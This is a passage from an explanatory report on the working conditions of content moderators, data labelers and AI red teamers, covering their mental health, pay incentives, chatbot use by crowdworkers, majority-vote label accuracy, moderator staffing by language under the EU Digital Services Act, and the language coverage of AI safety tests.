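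Moderators may find it hard to take the breaks they are formally offered. A former counselor at Sama said managers regularly refused requests for moderators to have "wellness breaks" because of the effect on productivity, according to Nairobi Law Monthly's *Meta and Sama face legal action in Kenya*.

**The right to refuse** is untested. Kim and colleagues let participants stop at any time with full pay, and one finished ten minutes early, but the study could not show how much this option protected anyone. The Chinese company's experience suggests that if only some workers can refuse, the material goes to those with the least power to say no. A client would need enough willing people or have to accept that some tests take longer.

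**Stable contracts** are also untested as a way to prevent distress, although there are good reasons to expect them to help people get treatment.

Companies accept some responsibility for these risks. OpenAI's guidance on external red teaming recommends mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. Gillespie and colleagues say that most major platforms now offer moderators mental health support and limit their exposure to the worst material. These commitments can weaken when companies outsource the work. OpenAI, for example, left its Kenyan labelers' mental health care to its contractor, Sama.

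### Treatment after the contract ends

Therapy for PTSD usually takes weeks or months, which can be longer than a moderator's contract. Workers who get counseling or health insurance through their employer can lose it along with the job. Many of the Kenyan moderators still needed help a year after they stopped moderating. Contractors may have poor insurance coverage even while they are working. Pendse and colleagues describe a moderator who had to ask full-time employees for money to see her psychiatrist.

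Short contracts also discourage people from asking for help, because a worker who hopes for a renewal next month has a reason to hide symptoms from a company counselor. At a large public red-teaming event in 2023, nobody used the therapists on call, and the organizers took this as a sign of safety. Gillespie and colleagues point out that people may have stayed away because of stigma or because they did not realize they needed help.

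Secrecy agreements add to the harm because a worker who has signed one may be unsure how much they can tell an outside therapist, or even their family. In the international sample, moderators who had discussed their job with fewer people had more severe symptoms of PTSD and depression, though illness may also have made them less willing to talk. Pendse and colleagues think that many agreements cover the weaknesses testers find but not how the work made them feel. A client could remove the uncertainty by writing an exception for medical care and peer support into the contract.

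Pendse and colleagues also propose an organization for red teamers modeled on SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. The union's members move from job to job but can qualify for health insurance by earning about $27,540 or working more than 106 days, consecutive or not. A similar scheme could keep red teamers insured between projects, but it would be harder to arrange across countries, and the lowest-paid workers might never earn enough to qualify.

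Employers could learn much more about the harm by testing workers before, during and after their employment, but few have a strong incentive to do so. As Gillespie and colleagues point out, monitoring can turn into surveillance, and bad results could increase the employer's legal liability.

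## How working conditions affect the quality of labels and tests

Poor working conditions plausibly make labels and tests worse, which would give clients a commercial reason to improve those conditions. Researchers have tested only parts of this idea, mostly on ordinary crowdwork. They have run experiments on pay and measured how often workers use chatbots. The evidence on time limits, turnover and fear of disagreeing comes mainly from workers' accounts.

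### Pay

In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts published a well-known experiment on pay and quality in crowdwork. They paid people online to put shuffled traffic-camera pictures, taken two seconds apart, back in order. Each participant worked at one of three pay levels and did not know about the others, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction*. Higher-paid participants did more work but were not measurably more accurate. Mason and Watts attributed the lack of improvement to anchoring, arguing that people who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money did not motivate them. Paying by quota produced better work for less money than paying for each piece.

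Later experiments found that some bonuses do improve quality. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, by Ho, Slivkins and colleagues, used randomized trials on Mechanical Turk to identify tasks on which workers did better when good work earned extra pay. *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, by Mao, Kamar and colleagues, found that the payment scheme affected both quality and speed even when workers earned about the same overall.

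In *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, John Horton, Daniel Chen and Aaron Shaw compared social and financial incentives. Social incentives had no measurable effect. Workers under the two best schemes averaged almost half a correct answer more than the control group's 2.08, according to Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011). One scheme penalized workers for disagreeing with others, and the other, the Bayesian truth serum, had workers predict their peers' answers.

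These experiments suggest that a client can't fix bad labels by raising pay alone. But they tested small payments for short tasks, so they provide little evidence about the effect of doubling a salary in Nairobi. Higher pay could improve labels by attracting better applicants or keeping experienced workers, and a single online session would not show either effect.

### Time per item

GlobalLogic, the employer of one rater of Google's Gemini models, cut her time limit for each task from 30 minutes to 15. In those 15 minutes she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, sometimes more, according to a Guardian investigation excerpted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). Ten raters told the newspaper they were disillusioned, partly because of tighter deadlines, and felt the product they were working on was not safe for users. They were in a good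 position to notice skipped checks, but nobody compared their ratings before and after the change.

Giving labelers time to discuss posts can reduce disagreement. *What a New Study Reveals About Content Moderation in Tigray* (Iyer, 2025) describes how seven people, including journalists, activists and a former moderator, labeled 55 posts a week about the war in Tigray for four months. The researchers wanted the labeling to take no more than an hour a week, which allows about 65 seconds per post, only slightly more than the 50 seconds some Kenyan moderators get. The group disagreed on 71% of posts at first and on 40% after structured discussion.

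The discussions also changed the results, with 51% of the final labels differing from those a simple majority vote would have produced. Labels reached through discussion are not necessarily right, since a confident person can talk others into a mistake. But a moderator with 50 seconds and no chance to consult anyone cannot correct labels this way.

Working quickly harms label quality less on simple tasks. A client that wants to know which pictures contain a dog can show workers a rapid stream of images and correct their mistakes statistically afterwards. That approach is unlikely to work for identifying threats whose meaning depends on the surrounding conversation.

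### Fatigue and repetition

Tighanimine and colleagues found that some Kenyan and Nigerian moderators had to stay until they had cleared the queue, sometimes after public transport had stopped for the night. The study did not measure the accuracy of the labels from those shifts, though tired people make more mistakes at many jobs.

There is better evidence that repetition affects judgment. People are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Lin, Savio and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect*, tested this on 199 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing firm, most of them in India or the Philippines. The moderators rated how interesting 16 headlines about Covid-19 were, did an unrelated task, and then judged the accuracy of those headlines and 32 new ones.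 They judged 48.5% of the repeated headlines to be true, against 45.3% of the new ones.

The difference is only about three percentage points after one earlier viewing, but moderators may see the same false claim many times. In a second experiment with 239 moderators, the researchers asked some of them to judge how accurate the headlines were, rather than how interesting, when they first saw them. This removed the effect for false claims.

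Lin and colleagues measured beliefs rather than mistakes in the moderation queue, and a moderator who has come to believe a false claim may still remove it if the guidelines are clear. Four of the eight authors worked for TaskUs, which might have an interest in a cheap remedy. However, the team registered its plans in advance and found similar results in large samples of the general public in both countries.

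### Turnover

GlobalLogic originally paid its full-time "super raters" $28 to $32 an hour, then hired others through contractors at $18 to $22, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. The article also reports an allegation that the company was gradually replacing experienced raters with lower-paid ones. The Nation (2025) reports that hundreds of GlobalLogic workers lost their jobs in the first months of 2025.

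Replacing experienced raters probably lowers label quality. Iyer describes three weeks as a short time to learn a moderation codebook. Three weeks of training would take up almost a quarter of a three-month contract, like one that Tighanimine and colleagues recovered from Teleperformance, and the worker might leave just as the difficult cases were becoming familiar. However, neither account of GlobalLogic compares the new raters' work with their predecessors', and some newcomers may have been just as good.

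### Fear of disagreeing

One of the Tigray researchers writes in Data & Society's *How Tech Platforms Fail to Protect Societies in Conflict Regions* that moderators who object to how their employer handles certain content can face wage cuts or lose job security. When workers stay silent for that reason, the client loses information about its own mistakes. In the Tigray project, one annotator sometimes persuaded all the others, which could not have happened if that person had been afraid to speak.

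The experiment by Horton, Chen and Shaw complicates this argument, since a penalty for disagreeing with other workers made workers more accurate. Presumably the threat made careless workers pay attention. Such a penalty should help on questions that most people can answer correctly if they try, but it could do harm when the majority is wrong, because a worker who knows better loses money for being right.

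Volunteer moderators, who have no wages at stake, often disagree. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 4.3 million log entries by volunteer moderators of 24 Reddit communities and found disputes in one in seven cases. Many involved behavior such as trolling, where the user's intent was unclear. Paid moderators work with different rules and material than these volunteers, so this rate is not a target for them. But if a supplier reports almost no disagreement on cases where intent is unclear, its workers may be guessing what the checker wants.

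Workers also need to know when they have made a mistake. The moderators studied by Tighanimine and colleagues were anxious about being constantly measured, but they never received their evaluation scores, which might have helped them improve their labels.

### Workers who use chatbots

A worker paid by the task can earn more by having a chatbot do it. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked people on Mechanical Turk in June 2023 to summarize medical abstracts. They trained a detector on human and machine summaries, checked its results against records of typing and pasting, and estimated that workers had used a chatbot for 33% to 46% of the 46 summaries.

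The same group ran a follow-up study on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that 27.6% of summaries came from a chatbot when workers faced no restrictions. Asking workers directly not to use one and showing the text as an image to prevent copying cut the share to 15.9%. The chatbot summaries kept more of the important keywords than the human ones but were much more similar to one another.

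Newer estimates of chatbot use by crowdworkers vary even more. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin gave 250 people a survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. Chatbot use ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Simply asking people not to use AI eliminated detectable use on Prolific. On Mechanical Turk, blocking copy and paste reduced chatbot use but made the data worse. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers said they had noticed chatbot responses.

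The largest study measured AI use directly and found much less of it. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with 712,930 of their submissions. Workers had used ChatGPT for 1% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it at least once. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

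The results are compatible, because chatbots are better suited to summarizing an abstract than to most Prolific studies. Sehgal and colleagues may also have missed some AI use, since most of the workers regularly used other AI services too. For routine work on a good platform, their study is better evidence than the early ones, but it does not cover Mechanical Turk or outsourcing firms where supervisors can see workers' screens.

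Clients should not be too reassured by the 1%, because the platform's checks caught almost nobody. Researchers approved and paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and were made under instructions that clearly banned AI. Prolific's detector does not screen choices, ratings or other short answers, which is the form most safety labels take. About half of the assisted submissions included such answers.

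Chatbot help can make labels better or worse. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people working with a model had higher agreement rates than people working alone, at 87% versus 81% on one measure and 77% versus 76% on another. The advantage was greatest on objective tasks, where a model with tools can check facts. On subjective tasks, the model can influence the worker's judgment. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that annotators often accepted a model's suggestions and did not work faster with them. In one set of items, annotators without suggestions used a certain label four times, while those who saw suggestions used it 19 times.

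### How majority votes repair errors, and when they fail

Clients can get reliable labels from unreliable workers by having several people label each item and taking the majority answer. Suppose three workers choose between two labels, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

all three right: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

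exactly two right: 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384

majority right: 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, or 89.6%

The second line includes a 3 because any of the three workers could be the one who is wrong. With five workers, the majority is right 94.2% of the time.

Majority voting depends on workers making different mistakes. If a badly written guideline leads all of them to mislabel the same 10% of items, adding more workers cannot raise accuracy above 90%. A shared chatbot can do even more damage. If two of three workers paste in the same answer from it, they outvote the third, and the client pays for three people's work but receives the chatbot's label.

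| Situation | One worker right | Majority of three right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent mistakes | 80% | 89.6% |
| Everyone wrong on the same 10% of items, independent on the rest | 80% | 86.9% |
| Two workers copy a chatbot that is right 80% of the time | 80% | 80% |
| Difficult items that most workers misread, with independent mistakes | 40% | 35.2% |

The last row shows that majority voting makes results worse when the typical worker is more likely to be wrong than right. This can happen when only a minority of workers understand a local expression. Iyer describes an outsourcing firm that settled moderators' disagreements by majority vote, so the larger ethnic group won whether or not it was right.

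A client can look for signs of copying in how often workers agree. Three independent workers who are each right 80% of the time should all give the same answer on only 52% of items. If they agree on 95%, they may be sharing answers, using the same chatbot or following the same misleading rule. Agreement can also be this high because many of the items are easy and a few are very hard, so the client should look at the items before accusing anyone.

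### Why red teaming needs different incentives

The most valuable thing a red team can find is a failure that nobody knew about. Reviewers can vote to confirm that a reply is harmful, but they will still miss any attack that no tester tried.

If one in 1,000 attack ideas would expose a weakness, a team that tries 1,000 independent ideas has a 63% chance of finding it. A team that writes 20 near-identical versions of each of 50 ideas also submits 1,000 prompts, but its chance could be as low as 5%. So the total of 45,000 prompts in Meta's Cannes project, for example, does not show how many different weaknesses the contractors looked for.

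Paying testers by the prompt rewards rewording known attacks over looking for new ones. Suppose a client pays 50 cents per prompt. One tester rewords a familiar trick 30 times an hour and earns $15 an hour. Another studies how the model handles an unusual dialect, writes six prompts an hour, and earns $3 an hour. After five hours, the second tester has found a new weakness and earned $15, while the first has earned $75 for repeating the same trick. Paying only for successful attacks would not solve the problem, because a trick that worked once will often work again with different words.

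These figures are invented, and none of the pay experiments involved red teaming. But Watts saw something similar among people sorting traffic pictures, where bonuses led those already doing badly to produce more mediocre work.

Repetition has some value, because variations on the same attack can show whether a developer has fixed a weakness or merely blocked one wording. One tester interviewed by Ren and colleagues used ChatGPT to rewrite single pieces of misinformation in many ways, and the whole team adopted the method because good examples were scarce. Another tester's manager told the team to avoid attacks already documented online, on the assumption that engineers had fixed them. That encourages new ideas, but someone still has to check that the documented attacks no longer work.

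A client could pay testers by the hour, so that they earn money even when their attacks fail, and add a bonus for each new weakness they find. Someone would have to group similar attacks and decide which count as new, and testers would need a way to challenge that decision. Paying only for new weaknesses would be riskier for testers, since a skilled tester could work for a week on a well-defended model and earn nothing.

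### The case that cheaper labor can be just as good

Outsourcing firms can reasonably argue that clients should judge labels by their accuracy, regardless of what the workers earned. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour. At that rate, having three workers label the same text costs $37.50 an hour. If each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote will be slightly more accurate than a single worker who charges $40 an hour and is right 89% of the time. Training and audits can make the three workers more accurate still.

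Experiments support parts of this case. In Mason and Watts's study, participants who were paid more were no more accurate, and a simple change to the instructions protected TaskUs moderators from the effect of repetition. Checking individuals can also work well when a few people cause most of the problem. In the study by Sehgal and colleagues, excluding the 21 heaviest users of ChatGPT would have reduced the rate of ChatGPT assistance from 1% to 0.4%.

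Outsourced red teamers may have an advantage over a developer's own staff. One person Ren and colleagues interviewed said that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for bugs in predictable places. An outsider whose contract allows it might try something the developers never considered.

The reply is strongest for tasks with clear answers. Gold items can catch careless work if the client keeps replacing them so workers can't memorize and share the answers, but they can't reveal mistakes that the client also makes. For disputed posts and unknown weaknesses, a client needs people who have time to think and can safely object. A strict target might rule this out, though a low hourly price does not.

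### From labels to a released model

None of these studies links conditions at a particular vendor to the safety of a released model. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains part of why this link is hard to establish. Annotators may legitimately prefer different answers, so there is often no true label to compare with their work. The finished model's performance is a poor measure of any one person's effort because it reflects many people's labels and is known only long afterwards. Developers also change the training method, the data and the filters between versions, and each change can hide the effect of bad labels.

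A developer could test whether labeling speed affects the quality of a safety filter by randomly assigning workers to label the same 10,000 items at either 60 or 30 an hour. It would then train a filter on each set of labels and compare the filters on difficult examples that people with local knowledge had discussed. At $12.50 an hour, with three readings per item and 90% of labels accepted, the two sets of labels would cost about $21,000.

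## How social media companies share moderators among languages

AI companies do not publish how they divide annotation or red teaming among languages. For content moderation, the division is partly public because European law requires the largest social media platforms to report how many moderators they have for each EU language. Some platforms have far more moderators for some languages than for others. It is harder to show how these differences affect users.

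### What the Digital Services Act makes platforms disclose

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Commission, these services must report on their moderation, including their moderators' language skills, at least every six months. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) quotes Article 42, which requires staffing figures for each of the member states' 24 official languages. A policy brief from the College of Europe proposes extending the law's language duties to widely used languages outside this group, starting with Arabic.

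When the first reports came out in late 2023, X, formerly Twitter, had one moderator with professional Dutch in a team of 2,294, according to Dutch News' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023). The European Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* reports that by its next report, X had cut its moderators by almost 20% and its coverage from 11 EU languages to seven. X dropped Bulgarian, Croatian, Latvian and Polish. Euronews (2024) quotes X's defense that automated tools are more effective than people.

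Outsiders can check little of that defense. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that X's report for the second half of 2025 gave accuracy figures for its automated moderation in only seven languages. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) points out that platforms don't have to disclose the language of the posts they act on. None of the eight platforms in that study did so voluntarily, according to a summary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program. The law therefore requires platforms to report how many of their moderators can read Spanish, for example, but not how many Spanish posts those moderators review.

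Staffing counts are hard to compare. The Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy's *Is There a Human in the Loop?* (2024), a Danish government study of eight platforms, reports that some of them count a moderator once for every language the person speaks. The Commission has since introduced a common template, and platforms published the first reports using it in early 2026. Trujillo and colleagues still found problems in those reports. X listed more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total, and YouTube reported 6,024 "language-agnostic" moderators without explaining what they do.

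### Dividing moderators by posts

Twenty-five moderators might be plenty for Maltese but far too few for Spanish. To compare languages, researchers divide the number of moderators by the volume of posts and express the result relative to English:

relative allocation = (moderators for the language ÷ its share of posts) ÷ (English moderators ÷ English share of posts)

X's spring 2024 report listed 25 moderators for Spanish and 1,570 for English. On one day in September 2022, Spanish made up 6.7% of original tweets and English 27.6%. Spanish therefore had 25 ÷ 6.7, or 3.7, moderators for each 1% of tweets, while English had 1,570 ÷ 27.6, or 56.9. Dividing 3.7 by 56.9 gives about 7%. The same calculation works for other languages:

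| Language | Moderators at X | Share of tweets | Moderators per 1% of tweets | Relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61 | 0.7% | 87.1 | 153% |
| English | 1,570 | 27.6% | 56.9 | 100% |
| French | 58 | 1.6% | 36.3 | 64% |
| Portuguese | 25 | 5.4% | 4.6 | 8% |
| Spanish | 25 | 6.7% | 3.7 | 7% |

*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* (Tonneau et al., 2025) compares the number of moderators with the volume of content in each language on X and YouTube. It averages staffing counts from 2023 and 2024 reports, and estimates content volume from a full day of tweets and a random sample of about 26,000 YouTube videos. Relative to content volume, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average 55% as many moderators as English on YouTube and 7.5% as many on X. Most other European languages had proportionally more moderators than English on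 YouTube, but on X only German and Bulgarian did. Bulgarian has so few tweets that even one moderator raises its ratio a lot. Italian had about as many moderators as Bulgarian on X but 78 times as many tweets.

The study also checked six platforms for languages with no moderators. YouTube, TikTok and Meta covered nearly all the EU's official languages, but X, LinkedIn and Snapchat had large gaps. The Media Leader's *Social platforms' 'language blind spots' in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* reports that 16 million X users in the EU, or 14% of the total, had no moderator for their national language. The figures were 8 million for LinkedIn and 7 million for Snapchat. Many of these people also post in other languages, so the number of affected users overstates how much content X's moderators could not read. In countries where an uncovered language is official, uncovered languages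 accounted for an average of 31% of tweets.

Double counting probably explains little of the gap on X. If all 171 moderators whom X listed for other languages were also in its English total, removing them from that total would raise Spanish's relative allocation only from 6.6% to 7.4%. Geography could matter more, because most Spanish and Portuguese speakers live in Latin America and the calculation for X uses tweets from the whole world. If X left moderators for Latin America out of an EU report, the calculation understates its allocation to these languages. Dutch News describes the 2,294 moderators in the first report as a global team, while the Daily Dot describes them as moderators for the EU.

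The researchers suggest several reasons why a company might favor some languages, including advertising revenue, labor costs, the amount of harmful content and pressure from regulators. German's high allocation on X is consistent with regulatory pressure, because Germany had its own law with fines of up to €50 million for platforms that systematically failed to remove illegal content. Even a language with as many moderators per post as English may have too few, because nobody has shown that X's 27 moderators for every million daily posts in English are enough.

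### What happened to hateful tweets

Staffing figures don't measure how well moderation works for users. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) studied its results using 375 million tweets and retweets, which covered all public activity on Twitter during 24 hours in September 2022. They sampled 540,000 tweets in eight languages and from four countries where most tweets are in English. Three trained native speakers labeled each tweet according to Twitter's own hate speech policy. About 0.29% of tweets were hateful, averaged across the eight languages.

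In February 2023, five months later, the researchers checked which tweets were still online. Of 706 hateful tweets in the random language samples, 144 (20.4%) were gone. Some users may have deleted their own tweets, so this figure may overstate Twitter's enforcement. Only 8.6% had disappeared because Twitter suspended the account. By comparison, 56% of scams and 50% of adult content were gone. After the researchers controlled for features of the tweets and their authors, hateful tweets were no more likely to disappear than neutral ones. Explicitly violent hateful tweets were no more or less likely to disappear than other hateful tweets.

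If more moderators meant better enforcement, German should have stood out. It did not:

| Language | Hateful tweets in sample | Gone after five months |
|---|---|---|
| English | 58 | 26% |
| Indonesian | 37 | 24% |
| Turkish | 151 | 23% |
| Arabic | 76 | 22% |
| French | 181 | 20% |
| Spanish | 97 | 18% |
| German | 74 | 16% |
| Portuguese | 32 | 9% |

The main statistical test found no significant difference between languages in how much being hateful affected a tweet's chance of removal. This is weak evidence of equal treatment, because the samples contained so few hateful tweets that the test could reliably detect only gaps of roughly 18 to 26 percentage points or more. A similar test on suspended accounts found variation, but the researchers could not attribute it to any one language.

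The raw percentages can also mislead, as Arabic's seemingly respectable 22% shows. Twitter suspended 27% of all the Arabic accounts in the sample but only 12% of those that had posted hate, so much of the removal in Arabic probably came from sweeps against spam.

The tweets were posted before Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, but the five months after they were posted include the change of owner. The researchers attribute most of the enforcement they saw to the old team, which stayed in place for about a month. The removal rates describe Twitter in 2022 and early 2023, and X may treat hate speech differently now.

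### What the reported staff could have done

The strongest evidence for a language gap in protection comes from a simulation in the same audit. An AI model scores every tweet for hatefulness, the system moves tweets with more early engagement up the list, and moderators work down from the top. Engagement means likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes, which the researchers use to approximate how many people see a tweet. The number of tweets that moderators can review in a day is:

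tweets reviewed = moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day ÷ reviewers per tweet

Tonneau and colleagues assumed that each moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, and that three moderators review each tweet. They took moderator numbers from X's first Digital Services Act report and assumed that 31% of the moderators worked on hate speech, because hate speech accounted for that share of X's manual decisions in 2024.

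That report listed 20 moderators for Spanish. Thirty-one percent of 20 is 6.2 people, who could review 6.2 × 100 × 8 ÷ 3, or about 1,650 tweets a day. The audit's figures imply roughly 12 million original Spanish tweets that day, so the moderators could review about one in 7,000. The 81 German moderators could review about one German tweet in 190.

X's moderators would have prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate speech across the six languages for which it reported staffing. English-, French- and German-language users would have had meaningful protection, but Arabic-, Spanish- and Portuguese-language users would have had almost none. X did not report staffing for Indonesian or Turkish.

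The result for Spanish is explained by having too few people to read what the software found, not by poor software. The best available model scored 0.28 at ranking hateful tweets in Spanish and 0.11 in English, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Arabic had both too few people and poor software, with a score of 0.08.

The 24.5% could be too low because X's 2023 figures come from after Musk's layoffs, and Twitter probably had more moderators when people posted these tweets. It could also be too high because the simulation assumes that moderators recognize every hateful tweet they review and remove it before it spreads further. Twitter's actual moderators may have reviewed a very different queue of tweets. The German removal rate suggests that extra staff help little unless the company directs them at hate speech.

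### The price of covering every language

Preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages would take 21,665 moderator positions and cost about $400 million a year, or 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. English alone would cost 1.3% of revenue, and German about $21 million. The researchers assumed a wage of $20 an hour for English. For each other language, they adjusted that wage to prices in the most populous country where that language is the main one. The adjusted wage was $15.15 for German, $10.94 for Spanish at Mexican prices and $4.53 for Arabic at Egyptian prices.

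Many moderators, including those in Nairobi, earn less than these wages. But clients pay for more than wages, as OpenAI's contracts with Sama show, and the audit leaves out management, training and premises. Its estimate of the work itself is more cautious, because it counts three reviewers per tweet. With one reviewer, the cost for all eight languages falls from 7.9% of revenue to 2.6%.

Judging by the audit's cost figures, English, French and German together would need only about 2,000 of the 21,665 positions. Arabic and Turkish raise the total because the software ranks hateful tweets in those languages so poorly that people have to read many more harmless tweets to find them. Better detection software for Arabic could save a lot of labor, but someone would first have to label enough Arabic text to train it.

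Tonneau and colleagues argue that better moderation is affordable because it costs less than the maximum fines. That is true for English, since Britain can fine a platform up to 10% of its global revenue, and it was true for German under the old German law. It is less clear for all eight languages together, because the cost, 7.9% of revenue, is above the DSA's maximum fine of 6% and not significantly below Britain's 10%. European fines also give X little reason to hire moderators for Arabic speakers in Egypt or Spanish speakers in Mexico.

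### Dialects within a language

A staffing report would count a Moroccan who reviews Tunisian posts as an Arabic-speaking moderator, even if they don't understand Tunisian slang. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group based in Washington, studied this problem in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. The group's *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) compares the four cases, using interviews with moderators, technology companies and activists and an online survey of 562 frequent social media users.

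Companies often had moderators from one country review posts from the whole surrounding region, including posts in dialects they did not speak, which led to many mistakes. An office in Nairobi may therefore have many Kiswahili-speaking moderators who still misread posts from Tanzania, the country with the most Kiswahili speakers. Some moderators also received English posts from around the world because they knew basic English.

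The Twitter audit offers some indirect support. The annotators who labeled English tweets from around the world agreed with one another less than those who labeled tweets from a single country. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the worldwide sample scored 0.42, while the samples from Kenya, Nigeria, India and the United States scored between 0.51 and 0.64. Each group had only three annotators, so individual differences could account for some of the gap.

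Poor coverage can produce too little moderation or too much. Some Quechua speakers posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because nobody seemed to moderate Quechua posts. But Quechua and Tamil speakers also worried about wrongful removals, and they were more likely than the other two groups to believe that companies wanted to silence them. The study relies on what users and moderators reported, so it cannot establish how often either mistake happens.

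Elswah and colleagues found that TikTok adapts some of its policies to local culture, while other large companies apply one set of rules worldwide. Local rules can account for meanings that a global policy misses, but they can also restrict people who challenge local norms that violate their rights.

JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns moderators content in their native language. Its users were largely satisfied, though the researchers question whether a much larger company could do the same. A global platform could at least record which dialects its moderators know and assign posts accordingly.

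Companies could also get help from people who already work on these languages. Researchers in the four regions have collected text in particular dialects, often with students and friends as annotators, but many felt that technology companies ignored them. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), based on interviews with 22 AI experts who work on the same four languages, attributes the weakness of automated moderation to low investment and systems designed around English, as well as a shortage of data.

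## Which languages and cultures AI safety tests cover

An AI developer can hire testers in Nairobi or Manila and still test its model only in English, using guidelines written in California to decide what counts as harmful.

A tester's location alone can help a little. A Kenyan red teamer who is free to choose the attacks might ask in English about Kenyan ethnic politics, a subject an American might not think of. A rater who scores fixed prompts against fixed rules has much less room to use local knowledge. For example, a rater in Manila may know exactly how people threaten one another in Tagalog but can't use that knowledge in an English test.

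A company can also assign posts to moderators who speak the right language but work in a different place from where the posts were written, as the regional moderation of Arabic and Kiswahili showed. Lien and Vishwanath's *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* cites a Facebook policy manager who disclosed that most reviewers of Mandarin posts were in Singapore, although many of the posts came from Taiwan and Hong Kong.

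A tester who comes from the right country and works in the right language still cannot speak for everyone there. *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023) describes focus groups in which people from India, Pakistan and Bangladesh discussed AI-generated images of South Asia. Only participants from an oppressed caste in India described demeaning clichés in pictures of Dalits, the people once called untouchables. Pakistanis and Bangladeshis commented more than Indians on how Indian the supposedly South Asian images looked.

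### Who has supplied the judgments

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, shows how little a tester's nationality can reveal about a test. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors hired through the freelance site Upwork and through Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a survey about themselves, about 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. But more than 96% of the training data was in English, and OpenAI's researchers wrote the labeling instructions. The labelers still had some influence, because the instructions left many cases open. They agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

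All 324 crowdworkers in Anthropic's early red-teaming project lived in the United States (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, 2022). OpenAI acknowledged in its report on GPT-4 that the 50-odd experts who tested the model typically had ties to English-speaking, Western countries. Gillespie and colleagues note that companies often compensate such experts with prestige, free access to models or job opportunities instead of money. Those rewards are worth most to people who already have an income and hope to work in the industry.

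At a public event during the 2023 DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas, more than 2,000 volunteers, including novices and children with no programming knowledge, tried to make large language models produce harmful content. They were probably more varied than a company's own red team, but only people who could get to the conference could take part.

Developers now publish most major models with a system card, a report on how they tested the model. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, lists seven languages for its main safety test: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The list omits Spanish, Portuguese, Bengali and Swahili, all widely spoken. The test covers 16 policy areas and measures how often the model avoids helping with harmful requests.

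The model gave a harmless response to 94.67% of harmful requests when testers used it without extra instructions, and to 99.53% on Anthropic's own chat service. Anthropic pools the seven languages in both figures, so readers can't tell how well the model works in Hindi, for example. If each language had the same number of prompts, an overall failure rate of 5.33% could mean that the model failed about 5% of the time in every language, or 3% of the time in six and 19% in the seventh. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the failures were answers that discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail.

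It is harder to tell where the testers are based than which languages the tests cover. Anthropic's own policy experts write the scenarios for its longer test conversations and review the transcripts. For cybersecurity, the company also hired outside testers, and it reports their firms, hours and number of prompts. Trajectory Labs, for example, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. These details don't show where the testers lived, although nationality matters less for finding software exploits than for recognizing insults.

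OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of tests representing difficult conversations from real use, chosen because earlier models did not yet handle them well. OpenAI scores the answers against its own safety policies. Drawing tests from real use can pick up local slang that staff at headquarters would not have invented, but it can also miss whole groups, because people who rarely use ChatGPT contribute few conversations. A bad answer in Odia can enter the test only if someone, or some software, recognizes that it was bad.

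### When people from several countries rate the same material

Researchers have tried to measure how much a rater's country matters by collecting far more ratings than a developer normally would. For the *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 173 people in the United States and India judge the safety of 990 English conversations with a chatbot. Each conversation got 60 to 70 ratings, and the dataset includes each rater's age, gender and ethnicity. A second part has 350 conversations, each with 123 ratings from people in the United States.

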